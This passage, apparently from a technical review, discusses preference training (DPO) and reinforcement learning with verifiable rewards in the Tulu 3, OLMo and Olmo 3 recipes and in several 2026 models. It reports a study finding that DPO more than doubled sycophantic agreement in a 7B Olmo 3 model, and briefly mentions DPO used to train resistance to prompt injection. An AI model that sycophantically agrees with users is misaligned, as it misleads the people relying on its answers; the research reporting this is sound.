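The number of preference pairs in a recipe is weak evidence of how many a model needs. As the developers added pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and a logic test rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell, while scores on AIME 2024 were still rising. The developers therefore tuned dataset size as they would a learning rate, using it to stop training early.

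Better responses didn't always make better pairs either. When the developers updated the judge and the models that wrote the responses, the average was 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from OLMo 2's older preference data. Nearly all the new responses were good, which left little contrast within each pair. Including weaker models and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4. Training on pairs labelled by model size gave 57.6, and training on both kinds of pairs gave 60.4.

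Average scores can also hide changes in behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed with users sycophantically more than twice as often after DPO as before it. Reinforcement learning did not remove this sycophancy. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training only on the pairs labelled by model size.

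### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces RLHF's reward model with an automatic check. The model writes answers to a problem, a program compares each one with the known solution or runs the code against tests, and training favours the answers that pass. For this stage, developers need only problems and a way to check the answers, not demonstrations or preference labels. The model always learns from its own current attempts.

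In Tulu 3, reinforcement learning added 0.4 points to the 8-billion-parameter model's average and nothing to the 70-billion-parameter model's. A year later, it raised the larger Olmo 3 Instruct model's AIME 2025 score by 34.6 points, more than twice DPO's gain. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also included open-ended chat, with a language model scoring the responses, so its use now partly overlaps with DPO's. *Olmo 3* reports no overoptimisation from removing the KL penalty, although the Think model's AlpacaEval score fell, which suggests that the training did some harm.

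The gains required much more compute. The longer run for the Think model took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. That is roughly a hundred times as much as a DPO run on the same model, not counting generating the preference pairs.

To find out whether DPO was still worth including, the developers ran reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Think model with and without it:

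| Training | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RL | 74.1 |

The full sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning did best, but the model trained with DPO was already ahead before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 after SFT alone, although the developers conclude that it yields greater improvements after DPO. On a mathematics test that reinforcement learning targeted, both starting points ended at about the same score. DPO's lead lasted on tests that reinforcement learning did not improve, such as AlpacaEval. Each result comes from a single run. In their release post for *Olmo 3*, the developers also write that neither SFT nor reinforcement learning alone is enough for models of this size.

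### Why stage-by-stage gains are hard to interpret

Developers tune each training stage with the next one in mind, so the gain after a stage doesn't reliably measure the method's value. Olmo 3 Instruct's developers removed chat pairs in which the two responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered the DPO model's mathematics scores, but reinforcement learning then improved that model more steadily and further than it improved a DPO model with higher scores.

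The order of the stages also affects how much of the improvement is credited to each method. The second method can improve only what the first left undone, and its measured gain includes the effect of its new data. A fair test would give both methods the same prompts and the same amount of compute, as the SFT control for Olmo 3 partly does. Such tests are rare at full scale because they are expensive.

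The settings in a published recipe may not suit another model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the Llama models in Tulu 3. The best DPO learning rate for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was $2\times10^{-6}$, ten times the rate Lambert and colleagues used for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3.

Much of the detailed evidence also comes from one institute. Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 share developers, code and tests, and some of those developers also worked on Geng and colleagues' study. Closed laboratories publish far less. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data. Published recipes can show that a sequence of stages works at full scale, but not that the strongest models use it or that another sequence would do worse.

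### DPO in the models of 2026

Some developers now run DPO after reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the training stages of Apertus 1.5 8B, an open multimodal model, as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), preference training raised the 8B model's average score on the developers' own benchmark suite from 49.3% to 54.8%, and the 70B model's from 55.3% to 61.2%. DPO can therefore still add five or six points after reinforcement learning, though the developers also used these benchmarks to guide their choices. In the final stage, a judge model reads each response alongside a charter of principles and writes feedback for the model to learn from. The 70B release omits this stage.

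DPO can also add one narrow behaviour at the end of training. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a research project on IBM's Granite 4.1 base models that began with SFT and five stages of reinforcement learning on about 169,000 prompts. The developers then used DPO to teach the model to handle prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads. This stage used only about 1,000 pairs, written partly by the model itself, which made about 31 updates in batches of 32. DPO came last so that the general training could not erode the new behaviour.

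Thomson's developers adapted the model through continued pretraining, then used DPO before reinforcement learning, with no separate SFT stage. *Thomson* (2026) explains that they chose this approach because DPO prepares the model for reinforcement learning much more cheaply. They ran DPO twice, first on a broad mixture of preference pairs and then on synthetic research tasks that require the model to act as an agent. They still used SFT as a component of the DPO objective where a task needed it to teach instruction following or format.

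Mistral moved to online DPO for its Ministral 3 models. It first uses SFT to train each model to match the output probabilities of the larger Mistral Medium 3, then applies online DPO, with a reward model labelling the pairs. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or offline DPO.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models extend reinforcement learning to preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes SFT, reinforcement learning in many environments at once, and RLHF, and calls this the company's first effort to scale up reinforcement learning after pretraining. The larger model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has a separate stage for software engineering, where each attempt takes much longer to generate. RLHF comes next, to improve instruction following and general conversation quality, which is much of what DPO does in Tulu 3.

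The later model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), also combines RLHF with several stages of reinforcement learning for agents. NVIDIA therefore still trains these models on preferences, but with a reward model instead of DPO. Training with simulated tools raised the later model's score on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, from 48 to 56.
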